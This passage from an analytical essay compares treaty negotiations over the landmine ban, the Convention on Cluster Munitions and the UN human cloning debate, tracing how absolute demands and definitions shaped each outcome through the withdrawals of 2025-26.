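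Campaigners tend to give another reason, that an absolute demand made any exception look illegitimate. After the conference, Axworthy praised a treaty with "no exceptions and no loopholes", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. If this explanation is right, the conference should have rejected exceptions no matter who asked for them, and it mostly did. Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants, but the other delegations did not agree, partly because they did not believe such mines existed. One state, evidently Venezuela, asked to be allowed to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". Maslen and Herby recall that the others rejected this outright because it would have undermined the whole treaty. Dislike of American pressure cannot explain that refusal, since the request did not come from the United States.

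Yet the treaty does have exceptions. The stock of mines that states may keep for training "shall not exceed the minimum number absolutely necessary". Italy wanted a more specific limit, but the delegates could not agree on one. Canada said it would keep about 1,500, and Germany spoke of "thousands, not tens of thousands", according to the notes to Maslen and Herby's article. Vehicle mines with anti-handling devices stayed legal because too many governments owned them. Delegates also readily compromised on timing. They raised the deadline for destroying stocks from three years to four and let badly affected countries apply for extensions of up to ten years to clear their land. They considered a transition period that any state could have used, but dropped it once it was clear that the version on offer would not satisfy the United States.

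The slogan protected some parts of the text much better than others. A government that openly asked for permission to use a banned mine did not get it, while the makers of anti-tank mines had their exemption written into the definition six months earlier, so they never had to ask for an exception at Oslo.

The same demand achieved little at the CCW review conference. The ICBL lobbied there for a total ban, and by the end more than 40 governments said they favoured one, but Wurst reports that only four backed language calling for a comprehensive ban in the conference itself. The campaign took the same position in Oslo the following year, but now no single state could block the text, and a government had to accept the goal in writing before it could take full part. The absolute demand probably helped most before the negotiations, when governments were deciding whether to accept that goal. Once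 97 of them had promised a "comprehensive ban", it was awkward for any of them to argue in public for mines of their own.

### Vehicle mines that people can set off

Without "primarily", the final definition covers a mine with two purposes if one of them is to explode when a person comes near. But the definition still includes "designed", so it depends on the mine's purpose, and it is unclear whether it covers a mine intended only for vehicles that a person can also set off. For example, some anti-tank mines have a tilt rod, a thin upright stick that fires the mine when a vehicle pushes it over. A person walking through long grass can also push it over.

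On 3 September, the Americans argued in the Oslo working group on definitions that their mixed systems were less dangerous to civilians than the vehicle mines the draft would permit. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not permit vehicle mines that an innocent act could set off. Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation, described the exchange in a day-by-day account published by Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project.

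The next day Britain proposed widening the definition of an anti-handling device. The draft covered devices that react when someone tries to "tamper with" the mine, and Britain wanted to add "or otherwise disturb". That would have exempted devices that went off when somebody stumbled against them. Norway asked for "otherwise intentionally disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organization of African Unity) supported Norway, while Sweden supported Britain. The British asked for time to think and accepted "intentionally" a day later. On 8 September Australia asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines are prohibited, and no delegation objected.

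Goose was an interested party, but the account is specific about dates and speakers, and Maslen and Herby describe the same argument, which lawyers called "the doctrine of the innocent act", so it is good evidence of what the negotiators understood. The treaty text is less clear. It uses "intentionally" in its definition of an anti-handling device, but does not state that a vehicle mine which a person can set off by accident is banned. A government can therefore argue that a tilt-rod mine is lawful because it was designed for vehicles. Campaigners can reply that it is banned because it works as an anti-personnel mine, but this amounts to judging the mine by its effects when the treaty's test is its purpose.

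Few governments publicly accepted the campaigners' reading after Oslo. Around 2000 Human Rights Watch listed vehicle mines that might explode from an unintentional act and put the models it thought most dangerous in a separate category. The list included mines from France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. It also included twelve Austrian mines, five of them in the most dangerous category, although Austria's ambassador had been the treaty's main drafter and had chaired the working group. Human Rights Watch asked the governments to say whether the listed mines were illegal and which triggers were too sensitive, but did not itself assert that the mines were illegal. Burkhalter wrote in 2000 that the member states had yet to clarify what counted as an intentional act or which anti-tank mines they could keep.

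The dispute did not prevent agreement. It concerns a fairly small class of weapons, and the states that owned them might not have joined a treaty that named tilt rods. But because the treaty does not name them, one army must destroy a type of mine that another army keeps under the same wording.

### The states that stayed out

The treaty came into force in March 1999, and 137 countries had signed it by the middle of 2000. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which were some of the largest producers, had not. The revised CCW protocol, which defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, was still the strictest rule that any of these states might accept.

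No plausible redrafting of the treaty would have brought in Russia or China, which knew what the ban covered and wanted to keep their mines. At the end of the Oslo conference, the Russian delegate complained that the treaty ignored the "legitimate interests" of states that had not taken part fully and that it contravened the CCW protocol. He preferred to discuss mines in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus and could not even agree on an agenda in 1997. China had stayed away from the process altogether. One senior source told Velin that the details on definitions and verification had cut off Russia, China and India, but the Russian delegate's complaints were about more than wording.

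The American case is different because Clinton offered to sign on stated conditions, one of which was a change to the definition. He left the offer open. The following year his administration promised to join by 2006 if the Pentagon had found alternatives by then. Burkhalter observed that this gave the Pentagon little reason to find any. The United States never joined, so a definition more acceptable to it would probably not have led to ratification, although it might have led to a signature.

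The United States' absence from the treaty did less harm than it might have. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for over two decades the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and was the largest funder of mine clearance. It transferred none until 2024, when President Biden approved a supply for Ukraine. This restraint may now be ending. On 2 December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's restrictive policy and removed the geographic limits on use. Commanders can now decide for themselves when to lay "non-persistent" mines, which switch themselves off, as those in the mixed systems of 1997 did.

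### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 no state had left the treaty. That March, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The Baltic states submitted their notices on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. After Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, the treaty bound 162 states in November 2026, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity.

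All five governments gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as their reason, saying it had changed their security (UN News, 2025). None of them is on record as objecting to the definition. This is unsurprising, because they wanted ordinary anti-personnel mines to defend a border with Russia or its ally Belarus, and every definition proposed since 1996 would have covered those. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

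The events better fit an older pattern, in which governments had doubts about giving up mines in 1997, joined later when the danger seemed remote, and left when it returned. Velin's list of delegations shows that Finland and the three Baltic states attended the Oslo conference only as observers, and Finland's representative told the closing session that his country would not sign for the time being. Poland, which was a full participant, is the exception.

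The ban's lack of exceptions may have mattered more than its definition. A member that wants even a few mines for an emergency can lawfully have them only by leaving the treaty. If the conference had accepted Venezuela's exception for "exceptional circumstances", the five states that left might have stayed, but the treaty would then have allowed them to lay mines whenever they felt threatened.

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. President Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw, but in July the government told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty from 18 July. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use the mines. An editor of Landmine Monitor said at a press conference that the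 drafters had taken "under any circumstances" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where its meaning was established (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

The other members met in Geneva in December 2025, without a Ukrainian delegation, and affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They also expressed "regret" at the five lawful withdrawals, a response that New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama thought too mild. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* describes Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines as the most serious violations in the convention's history, but stresses that Russia, which never joined, lays them on a far greater scale. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not submitted a formal notice of withdrawal.

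Kyiv's difficulty comes directly from the Oslo conference's refusal to let a state leave the treaty if it was attacked, as the United States had wanted. Others argued that such an exit would release governments from the rule in wartime, when civilians needed it most. The conference followed a model proposed by Mexico, a clause from the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions under which a withdrawal cannot take effect while the war continues.

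## Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions harm civilians during an attack by scattering bomblets over a wide area, and they leave behind duds that can explode later. The United States dropped at least 260 million bomblets on Laos during the Vietnam War, according to figures in Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge*, and the duds have killed or injured some 11,000 people there. Seven governments proposed a ban in 1974 and thirteen did in 1976, but neither proposal succeeded.

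Interest revived in the summer of 2006, when Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah. As Docherty recounts in *Breaking New Ground* (2009), most of them fell in the last 72 hours of the war, when a ceasefire was imminent. UN officials first estimated that a million had not exploded, and deminers later halved that estimate.

At the CCW review conference that November, Sweden presented a declaration by 25 states, including Lithuania, calling for a ban on cluster munitions that were, for example, "unreliable and/or inaccurate". A rival British text, agreed with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, provided only for another meeting of experts on how existing law applied. The conference worked by consensus, and the British text prevailed. As the conference ended, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced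 a meeting in Oslo to start work on a treaty outside the CCW.

The fullest account of what followed is Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). Borrie worked for a UN research institute, attended many of the meetings and wrote the history with Norwegian funding, but also recorded more than 90 interviews, some with diplomats who had resisted the ban.

### The phrase and who could sign it

Nobody has established who first wrote "unacceptable harm". Norwegian diplomats used versions of the phrase in June 2006, and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch used it at the review conference. Campaigners first used it to settle a disagreement among themselves. In January 2007 the leaders of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, met in Suffolk to agree on what to demand. Handicap International, Norwegian People's Aid and the British group Landmine Action wanted a plain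 call for a ban. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to target "inaccurate and unreliable" weapons, because they thought more governments would agree. They compromised by calling for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and leaving members free to campaign for a total ban. Borrie writes that nobody at the meeting seems to have liked the compromise much.

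Diplomats had the same disagreement in Oslo. Germany wanted the declaration to include a German definition, which would have protected the more advanced weapons it planned to buy. Other states, many of which owned no cluster munitions, wanted to ban anything that resembled one. Either definition would have driven some governments away. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat in charge, set out to convince both sides that the ambiguity was constructive and that they could settle the definition during the talks.

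Støre's letter of invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which implies that others do not. The draft declaration dropped "those", which left room for a total ban. The British noticed the change and worried about it.

Norway left little else undecided. Besides the 2008 deadline for a binding treaty, the declaration listed use, production, transfer and stockpiling as the acts to prohibit, and named Lima, Vienna and Dublin as the next meeting places.

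On the last morning, delegates from NATO countries hurried in and out of the hotel to phone their capitals. Goose feared that Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, South Africa and Britain would all refuse to sign, but they all did. Egypt and Finland also signed, to general surprise. Only Japan, Poland and Romania declined to sign, and Japanese officials said the question needed more debate, including in the CCW.

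Most of the NATO signatories said that somebody still had to determine which weapons caused unacceptable harm, and they expected their newer models not to be among them. The British government had coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the older ones it was ready to give up.

Some governments objected to the whole plan. The United States, which Norway does not seem to have invited, had already called it unhealthy for the CCW. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia stayed away throughout. Others thought the phrase was too weak. In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Riordan, a New Zealand military lawyer who chaired part of the later talks, recalls resistance to the implication that some harm to civilians would be "acceptable". Riordan thinks the dispute was largely semantic, but it was also about substance, since the governments that liked the implication hoped to use it to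 keep their weapons.

### Proposals for keeping some models

Many countries that owned cluster munitions wanted to separate acceptable types from unacceptable ones by their failure rate. In April 2007 Germany circulated a draft CCW protocol that would have banned types with more than 1 percent duds and allowed accurate, reliable ones for another ten years. The United States had set itself the same 1 percent standard in 2001, for weapons it bought from 2005, but the Pentagon then waived it for a new rocket carrying 404 bomblets, up to 4 percent of which could fail at some ranges. Twelve of these rockets fired together could leave more than 190 duds. Even at 1 percent they would leave about 48, so weapons with a low failure rate can still leave many duds if an army fires enough of them.

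Britain and Switzerland based their case for an exemption on the self-destruct fuse, a backup that should blow up any bomblet that fails on impact, and cited the Israeli-designed M85 artillery bomblet as an example. Other proposals would have exempted weapons that held fewer than ten submunitions, the negotiators' term for bomblets. Britain also asked for an exemption for "direct fire" weapons, because its attack helicopters fired rockets loaded with M73 submunitions. British delegates argued that these rockets flew on a flat path, but they could not explain why that made the duds safer.

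The M85 was the natural test of the good-and-bad approach because Norway and Britain had both regarded it as the best of its kind. Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, investigated how it had performed in Lebanon. Her organisation was clearing unexploded weapons there, and the head of the UN clearance operation gave it sites where M85s with self-destruct fuses had landed. Østern worked with Colin King, a former British army bomb-disposal expert, and Ove Dullum, a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They compared the failures on the ground with the results of the Norwegian government's firing tests.

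At a meeting of experts that the ICRC held in Montreux in April 2007, Dullum presented early findings that the failure rate in Lebanon was probably above 5 percent, which the tests had not predicted. Asked why armies did not test bomblets under realistic conditions, Dullum answered that Norway would then have an unexploded ordnance problem of its own. A Swiss official, when pressed, explained his government's confidence in its M85s by saying that they had been assembled in Switzerland.

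Østern, King and Dullum published their full results at the Vienna conference in December 2007. The M85's makers and owners had claimed a failure rate of about 1 percent, but the rate in Lebanon was about 10 percent. The three concluded that self-destruct fuses may reduce the number of duds but cannot keep it to an acceptable level, and they rejected the idea that some duds are harmless. Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban, but its findings are harder to discount on that ground because Dullum worked for a defence ministry's research establishment and the comparison used government tests. Owners of the M85 offered little except denials. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain went on defending self-destruct fuses for months, but after Vienna few other delegations took the argument seriously.

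### Who had to prove what

In the same weeks, the structure of the draft treaty changed. The text that governments discussed in Lima in May 2007 banned a "prohibited cluster munition", and governments that owned cluster munitions took this to mean that other kinds would remain legal. The campaigners Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes feared that the next version would formally divide the weapons into good and bad. In October, Nash wrote to the seven governments steering the process and asked them to define cluster munitions broadly, ban them all and only then consider exclusions. Owners would then have to provide "a higher level of evidence to justify their claims".

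The Austrian government sent out the new draft three weeks before the Vienna conference. The article setting out the ban no longer mentioned unacceptable harm. It prohibited cluster munitions, which the next article defined as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. The draft then had the words "It does not mean the following" and three lettered lines containing only dots. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose words for one of those lines and defend them.

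Moyes and the sociologist Brian Rappert have argued that this reversed the burden of proof. In the CCW, the burden had been on critics, and governments could always reply that their newest version was better. The change mattered most when nobody knew how a type behaved in battle, because the old approach left such a type legal and the new one banned it. Companies have made more than 210 types of cluster munition, and evidence as detailed as the M85 study can have existed for only a few.

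Several owners, including France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain, tried to revive the old approach in Vienna by citing the Red Cross's call for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. They proposed accuracy and reliability as tests for deciding which models to keep. Red Cross delegates replied that they had used the two words to describe nearly all existing cluster munitions, not to exempt some. The phrase could be read as describing all cluster munitions or only some of them, much the same ambiguity that Norway had created on purpose.

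By then the states that owned cluster munitions were outnumbered. Most of the 49 states in Oslo had been Western and industrialised, but 138 registered for Vienna, and many of the newcomers were poor countries that had suffered from mines or bomblets. About 15 governments, most of them American allies, formed the Like-minded group. Diplomats called the much larger group that opposed any exemption the "tee-totallers". The governments that had signed the February promise without defining its terms were therefore negotiating the definition in December with a different set of states.

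The Like-minded tried to change the draft at the next conference, in Wellington in February 2008. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired it, refused to negotiate the text there and told them to bring their proposals to Dublin. They complained bitterly but endorsed the Wellington declaration, which governments had to do to take full part in the final talks.

### The exclusion list

The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008 with 107 governments taking part. MacKay, now responsible for the definition, let campaigners and the Red Cross into the talks and asked those proposing each exemption what their weapon did to civilians. Colin King was there to give a technical opinion. On 21 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, told his negotiators to work for a ban on cluster bombs that cause unacceptable harm. The M85 study had made it hard to argue that such a ban would cover only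 the older models.

The final definition covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes mines, which have their own treaties; weapons that release flares, smoke or radar decoys; air defence weapons; and weapons that produce electrical or electronic effects. Any other munition that fits the definition is illegal unless it meets all five conditions in the table. Docherty considers the requirement to meet all five one of the treaty's main advances.

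The table applies them to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb whose submunitions look for vehicles.

| Condition | Does the Sensor Fuzed Weapon meet it? |
|---|---|
| The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No, it contains more |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms | No, each weighs less |
| Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target | Yes, it searches for individual vehicles |
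| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Its maker, Textron, said it had several backups to make duds harmless |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | As above |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the American CBU-105 because it fails two of the treaty's conditions for exemption, and failing any one is enough. The weapon would probably have been allowed under a test based on failure rates, since it reportedly met the Pentagon's 1 percent standard. The M85 submunition is also banned, because it has no sensor and its self-destruct fuse is mechanical rather than electronic. The treaty allows the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two submunitions designed to find and attack armoured vehicles.

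The line has a reasonable basis. Moyes argued that cluster munitions are objectionable because they spread explosive force over an area, and two large submunitions that each seek out a tank do this much less than hundreds of small ones. But the line also suited several governments in the negotiations. Norway wanted to protect weapons like BONUS, and after Wellington its officials held private talks with the French. France also wanted to keep a missile that attacks runways with heavier submunitions, which the 20-kilogram limit excludes from the definition. Britain obtained the exemption for air defence at the last minute, for reasons that baffled the campaigners. The maker of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon had sent people to brief researchers and campaigners, but the American government was not at the conference to argue for the weapon.

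The treaty also kept part of the original effects test, since it introduces the five conditions as a way "to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from duds. The Coalition's negotiators told their members that a weapon could meet all five conditions and still be illegal if it turned out to have those effects. A government that owned such a weapon could answer that it had met the treaty's conditions. The treaty's members have not yet had to decide between these readings for a particular weapon.

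### "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes"

This slogan hung on a huge banner in the campaign's headquarters at the Dublin conference, while its negotiators were down the corridor discussing exceptions. They had decided that if they only insisted on no exceptions, the states that owned cluster munitions would write the exceptions without them. Moyes spent his time rebutting the arguments for self-destruct fuses and direct fire, and trying to win over undecided states such as Australia and Canada.

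On the second day the negotiators told the other campaigners that a Norwegian proposal close to the final list was gaining support. The negotiators thought it was a triumph because it would outlaw the M85, the M73 and almost everything else the participants owned. Some campaigners were furious. They had spent months helping delegates from Africa, Latin America and elsewhere argue against any exclusion, and few had been able to follow the talks because the Irish hosts allowed the Coalition only four speakers in the room. The next morning Moyes took their questions while Nash put the Coalition's draft statement on a large screen for everyone to edit.

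MacKay had a similar problem with the governments that opposed any exclusions on principle and did not want to negotiate over a list of them. He kept repeating that he understood their position and asked them to consider what exclusions might look like if there were any. The paper he sent to the conference president on Thursday recorded a formal proposal to delete the whole provision, although delegates had by then agreed on most of the provision's contents.

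The demand for no delays fared better. Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland wanted a transition period in which members could keep using banned weapons until they had bought replacements. The Swiss tried to postpone the debate, but Mexico insisted on having it at once. Nearly sixty delegations spoke against a transition period, and Switzerland and Germany had to drop the proposal. The campaign could hold firm more easily here because everyone understood a request to keep using a weapon the delegations had just condemned, whereas deciding whether a sensor makes a shell something other than a cluster munition took expertise, for which most delegations relied on King or the campaigners.

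### Joint operations with non-members

The largest concession concerned military cooperation with countries outside the treaty and had little to do with the definition. The draft forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibited, wording close to the landmine treaty's. Allies of the United States worried that their soldiers could face prosecution if they called for air support and an American pilot dropped a cluster bomb. The United States encouraged this worry by circulating a paper to NATO governments warning that the treaty would damage the alliance. During the Dublin talks a State Department official, Stephen Mull, claimed that American warships carrying cluster munitions would be unable to join disaster relief with members of the treaty.

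Norway, a NATO member, saw no great difficulty in joint operations with states outside the treaty, because allies already fight together under different treaties. Borrie (2012) argues in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, using leaked diplomatic cables, that the United States manufactured the issue to slow its allies down. Still, Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain treated resolving it as a condition of joining, and the conference accepted a new Article 21.

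Under Article 21, members must urge other states to join and must try to discourage them from using cluster munitions, but may take part in military operations with states that use them. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is entirely their own. Riordan defends this as realistic, since soldiers who need help can seldom choose what their rescuers fire, and denies that it lets members ask an ally to do what they may not do themselves. The Cluster Munition Coalition called Article 21 the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text".

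At the Dublin conference, the British delegation asked for a clause allowing members to host states that did things the treaty banned, because American forces used bases on British territory and probably kept cluster munitions there. Many delegations saw this as a way out of the ban. Britain gave up the clause late on the second Tuesday, and the treaty does not mention the subject. In 2010, Human Rights Watch still listed foreign stockpiles and the movement of weapons across members' territory among the points for members to settle. The conference defined cluster munitions in some detail but left the treaty ambiguous about what a member may do when an ally has them.

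### What the open phrase did

The states in Dublin adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008, fifteen months after Oslo. The phrase alone does not seem to explain this, because the European Union tried almost the same words in the CCW without getting a treaty. In June 2007 it proposed that the CCW negotiate a treaty, also by the end of 2008, on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The CCW's members could not agree on this and settled for a mandate to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. In January 2008 their experts, led by Russia, tried to write a definition and produced a draft with at least twenty sets of square brackets. Many of the same diplomats took part in both processes. The CCW talks went on until late 2011, when more than fifty states, most of them members of the new treaty, refused to accept a weaker agreement.

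The phrase was not enough on its own, but it kept Britain, France and Germany in the negotiations, which a strict definition would not have done in February 2007. The definition those governments preferred would probably have exempted the M85, because nobody yet had the figures from Lebanon. Norway left the matter open for ten months, which gave Østern and her colleagues time to finish their study and states without cluster munitions time to join. The deadline stopped states that owned the weapons from using the same delay to wait for public interest to fade. The rules also mattered, because Britain could neither block the Vienna draft nor stay out without embarrassment.

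Other factors made the states that owned cluster munitions easier to persuade. French officials had reviewed their stocks and found most cluster munitions of limited use. On the day the Dublin conference opened, several retired British generals wrote to *The Times* urging the government to give up all its stocks. In a British poll commissioned by Landmine Action and its partners, nearly 80 percent of respondents supported a ban. These governments might have accepted a fairly strict treaty however the Oslo declaration was worded. But they fought to keep the M85 through four conferences, which suggests that they would not have agreed to give it up at the start.

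A government that signs an open-ended promise takes a risk, and some of the Like-minded felt they had been trapped. Egypt and Finland, whose signatures had caused surprise in Oslo, never joined the treaty.

### Use, transfers and a withdrawal

Ninety-four states signed the convention in December 2008, and it came into force on 1 August 2010. The largest producers and users remain outside it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A different definition would hardly have changed this. These states could have proposed their own definition in the CCW talks, but Russia, China, India and Pakistan doubted that any new rules were needed.

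The treaty may still have influenced some countries that have not joined it. About 130 countries condemned the Syrian government's use of cluster munitions in its civil war, which Riordan cites as evidence of stigma. The stigma has not prevented their use in Ukraine, where Russia has used them widely since it invaded in February 2022 and Ukrainian forces have used them too. Neither country belongs to the treaty.

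In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine American artillery shells filled with bomblets. Congress had prohibited exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, so Biden had to use a waiver. Pentagon officials said that no more than 2.35 percent would fail. Because the rule was based on failure rates, officials under pressure could relax the limit without giving up the principle. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the convention, distanced themselves from the decision. The shells reportedly crossed Germany, also a member, on their way to Ukraine, which raised the question about transit that negotiators had left open in Dublin.

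Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the convention, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first country to do so, a few months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty. The government argued that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon that Russia was using. It did not object to the convention's five conditions or ask for another. Lithuania had been one of the 25 states that called for restrictions in 2006, before the convention was signed in Oslo, and it had no cluster munitions of its own.

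## Human cloning

In the weapons cases, governments that owned a weapon argued with governments that wanted to ban it. But every government that spoke about cloned babies at the United Nations in 2002 was firmly against them. France and Germany had proposed a treaty to ban them the year before, but in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. Governments had been divided over another use of the same technique.

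Scientists usually clone an animal by replacing the nucleus of an egg cell, which holds nearly all the cell's genes, with the nucleus of an adult's body cell. They then stimulate the egg to divide, and within a week it can become an embryo, a tiny ball of cells. This method produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. Reproductive cloning and research cloning both start this way and differ only in what happens to the embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant it in a woman's womb, and the child would share the adult's genes. In research cloning, scientists remove the embryo's cells, which destroys it, and grow them in a dish to obtain stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. Supporters call this therapeutic cloning because they hope to use the cells to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease.

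### The narrow proposal

France and Germany wanted a binding treaty that banned reproductive cloning and left research cloning for later. According to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, they knew that a ban on both kinds of cloning would not win wide enough support. Both countries had already banned research cloning at home, and the treaty would have let any other country do the same.

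The General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to work out a negotiating mandate, but some sponsors of the 2001 resolution later opposed its approach. In *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, Arsanjani (2006), who worked in the UN's legal office, names ten of them, including Italy, Portugal, Spain and Uganda.

The French and Germans had hoped that the United States would voice its objections without blocking the treaty. By early 2002, however, American diplomats were lobbying other delegations against it. That autumn about 40 countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. This was enough to prevent consensus in the Assembly's legal committee, which could decide by majority vote but traditionally seldom did.

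Christian Much, the German delegate, told the committee in October 2002 that a cloned baby might be only a year or two away, citing an announcement by two doctors that he considered credible. He warned that an "all-or-nothing approach" could lead to nothing and so help fraudulent doctors and religious sects. According to the United Nations press summary, Liechtenstein's delegate argued that the narrow treaty would discourage unethical behaviour in all countries and encourage it in none. The committee put off the decision for a year.

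### The demand for a total ban

The rival demand was broad but specific. The resolution that Costa Rica introduced in October 2004 called for a treaty against any cloning that produced a human embryo, whatever the purpose. It explicitly exempted cloning to produce DNA molecules, organs, tissues, plants, cells other than human embryos, and animals other than humans (United Nations, 2004). States were to prohibit research on human cloning until the treaty was adopted, so the interim ban also had a defined end.

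Opponents understood the demand well enough to refuse it. The British delegate said that his government would not help negotiate such a treaty or sign it, and that research cloning would continue in Britain. A more precise definition would not have changed this position.

Supporters of the total ban made a moral argument and a practical one, that nobody could enforce a partial ban. Once laboratories had cloned embryos, the American delegate said in 2002, it would be virtually impossible to control what the laboratories did with them. The Vatican's observer added that nobody could tell a cloned embryo from the embryos that fertility clinics implant every day. The British replied that their own law already separated reproductive cloning from cloning for research. It made reproductive cloning illegal, required a licence for all embryo research and allowed none on embryos older than 14 days.

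The British example shows that a country with a strong regulator can allow research cloning while banning reproductive cloning, but supporters of a total ban were worried about scientists working in countries without one. The delegate from Sierra Leone thought that unscrupulous people would misuse research cloning and that poor women would suffer most. This fear is reasonable, but it also counts against a total ban, because a government that could not stop a doctor from implanting a cloned embryo would also struggle to find out that a laboratory had made one.

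The moral argument did not depend on enforcement. The Ethiopian delegate told the committee that human life begins at conception, so killing embryos was killing human beings. On this view, the narrow treaty would forbid scientists to let a clone be born but allow them to create one and destroy it. The American delegate, Susan Moore, said that a partial ban would in effect approve "the creation of a human embryo for the purpose of destroying it". Kenya's delegate compared cloning with human rights, where governments apply a universal standard despite their cultural differences. These speeches are in the United Nations' *Ethical issues stressed as Legal Committee continues debate on two draft texts* (2004).

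Belgium, by then the leader of the states seeking a narrow ban, denied that its draft recommended or justified research cloning. It was legally right, since a treaty does not permit something merely by leaving it out. But governments sometimes treat a narrow ban as approval of whatever it omits, as the United States did with the battlefield lasers that Protocol IV left out. Supporters of a total ban therefore had some reason to fear that a narrow treaty would make research cloning look respectable.

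### Eighty votes to seventy-nine

In early 2003 the German parliament told its government to change its position at the UN. Many members disliked a treaty that seemed to approve research cloning, if only indirectly. Germany and France kept looking for a compromise, but other countries now led the two camps.

The narrow proposal had also changed. The French and German text had said nothing about research cloning, but the draft that Belgium introduced in 2003 required each state to ban, suspend or regulate it. Belgium later explained that some delegations had wanted one treaty to deal with both kinds of cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society, however, describes the new wording as an explicit endorsement of research cloning. The draft was more precise, but harder for opponents of research cloning to accept, because it explicitly allowed states to regulate the practice instead of banning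 it.

That autumn, forty-five states sponsored a resolution for a total ban, and fourteen sponsored Belgium's. Germany and France asked the committee to keep looking for a solution that everyone could accept. The American delegate answered, in the words of the United Nations summary, that "the convention, not consensus, was the goal", and added that the committee had voted before.

On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Countries voted to postpone for different reasons. Britain and Singapore wanted to protect research cloning. France and Germany banned research cloning at home but thought that a treaty process opened by a divided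 vote would fail. Others were undecided. A month later the General Assembly returned the subject to its agenda for 2004, a year earlier than the committee had decided.

Supporters of a total ban were confident they had the votes to open negotiations on their own terms, and they expected more countries to join once talks began. The threat of a majority vote had worked in the landmine talks, but it was less useful here because the treaty was meant to control laboratories, and several of the governments with the most advanced ones had refused to take part.

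### From a treaty to a declaration

By October 2004 more than sixty states were sponsoring Costa Rica's resolution and more than twenty were sponsoring Belgium's. Singapore's delegate complained that an "all-or-nothing attitude" had paralysed the process for three years, and warned Costa Rica's supporters that they might end up negotiating only among themselves. China, which had wanted the treaty to ignore research cloning altogether, made what it called an important concession by accepting that the treaty could include rules for regulating it. This did not help because Costa Rica's supporters wanted research cloning prohibited.

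Research cloning seemed more promising than ever in 2004, because South Korean scientists had announced in February that they had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. At the UN, the South Korean delegate argued that a total ban would take away the hopes of hundreds of millions of patients. In January 2006, investigators found that the cloning claim was fraudulent.

Arsanjani suggests that American politics also encouraged delay. The Bush administration's support for a total ban was a Republican position, and some delegations thought that a change of president in November 2004 might soften it. Bush won, and on 19 November the legal committee avoided another divisive vote by giving up on a treaty for the time being. It agreed to work on a declaration instead, using an Italian text.

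Belgium had told the committee in October that a treaty would already exist if governments had followed the path that France and Germany first suggested. The claim is plausible but hard to prove. Every state wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but from 2002 a large group objected to any treaty limited to that ban.

### "Inasmuch as"

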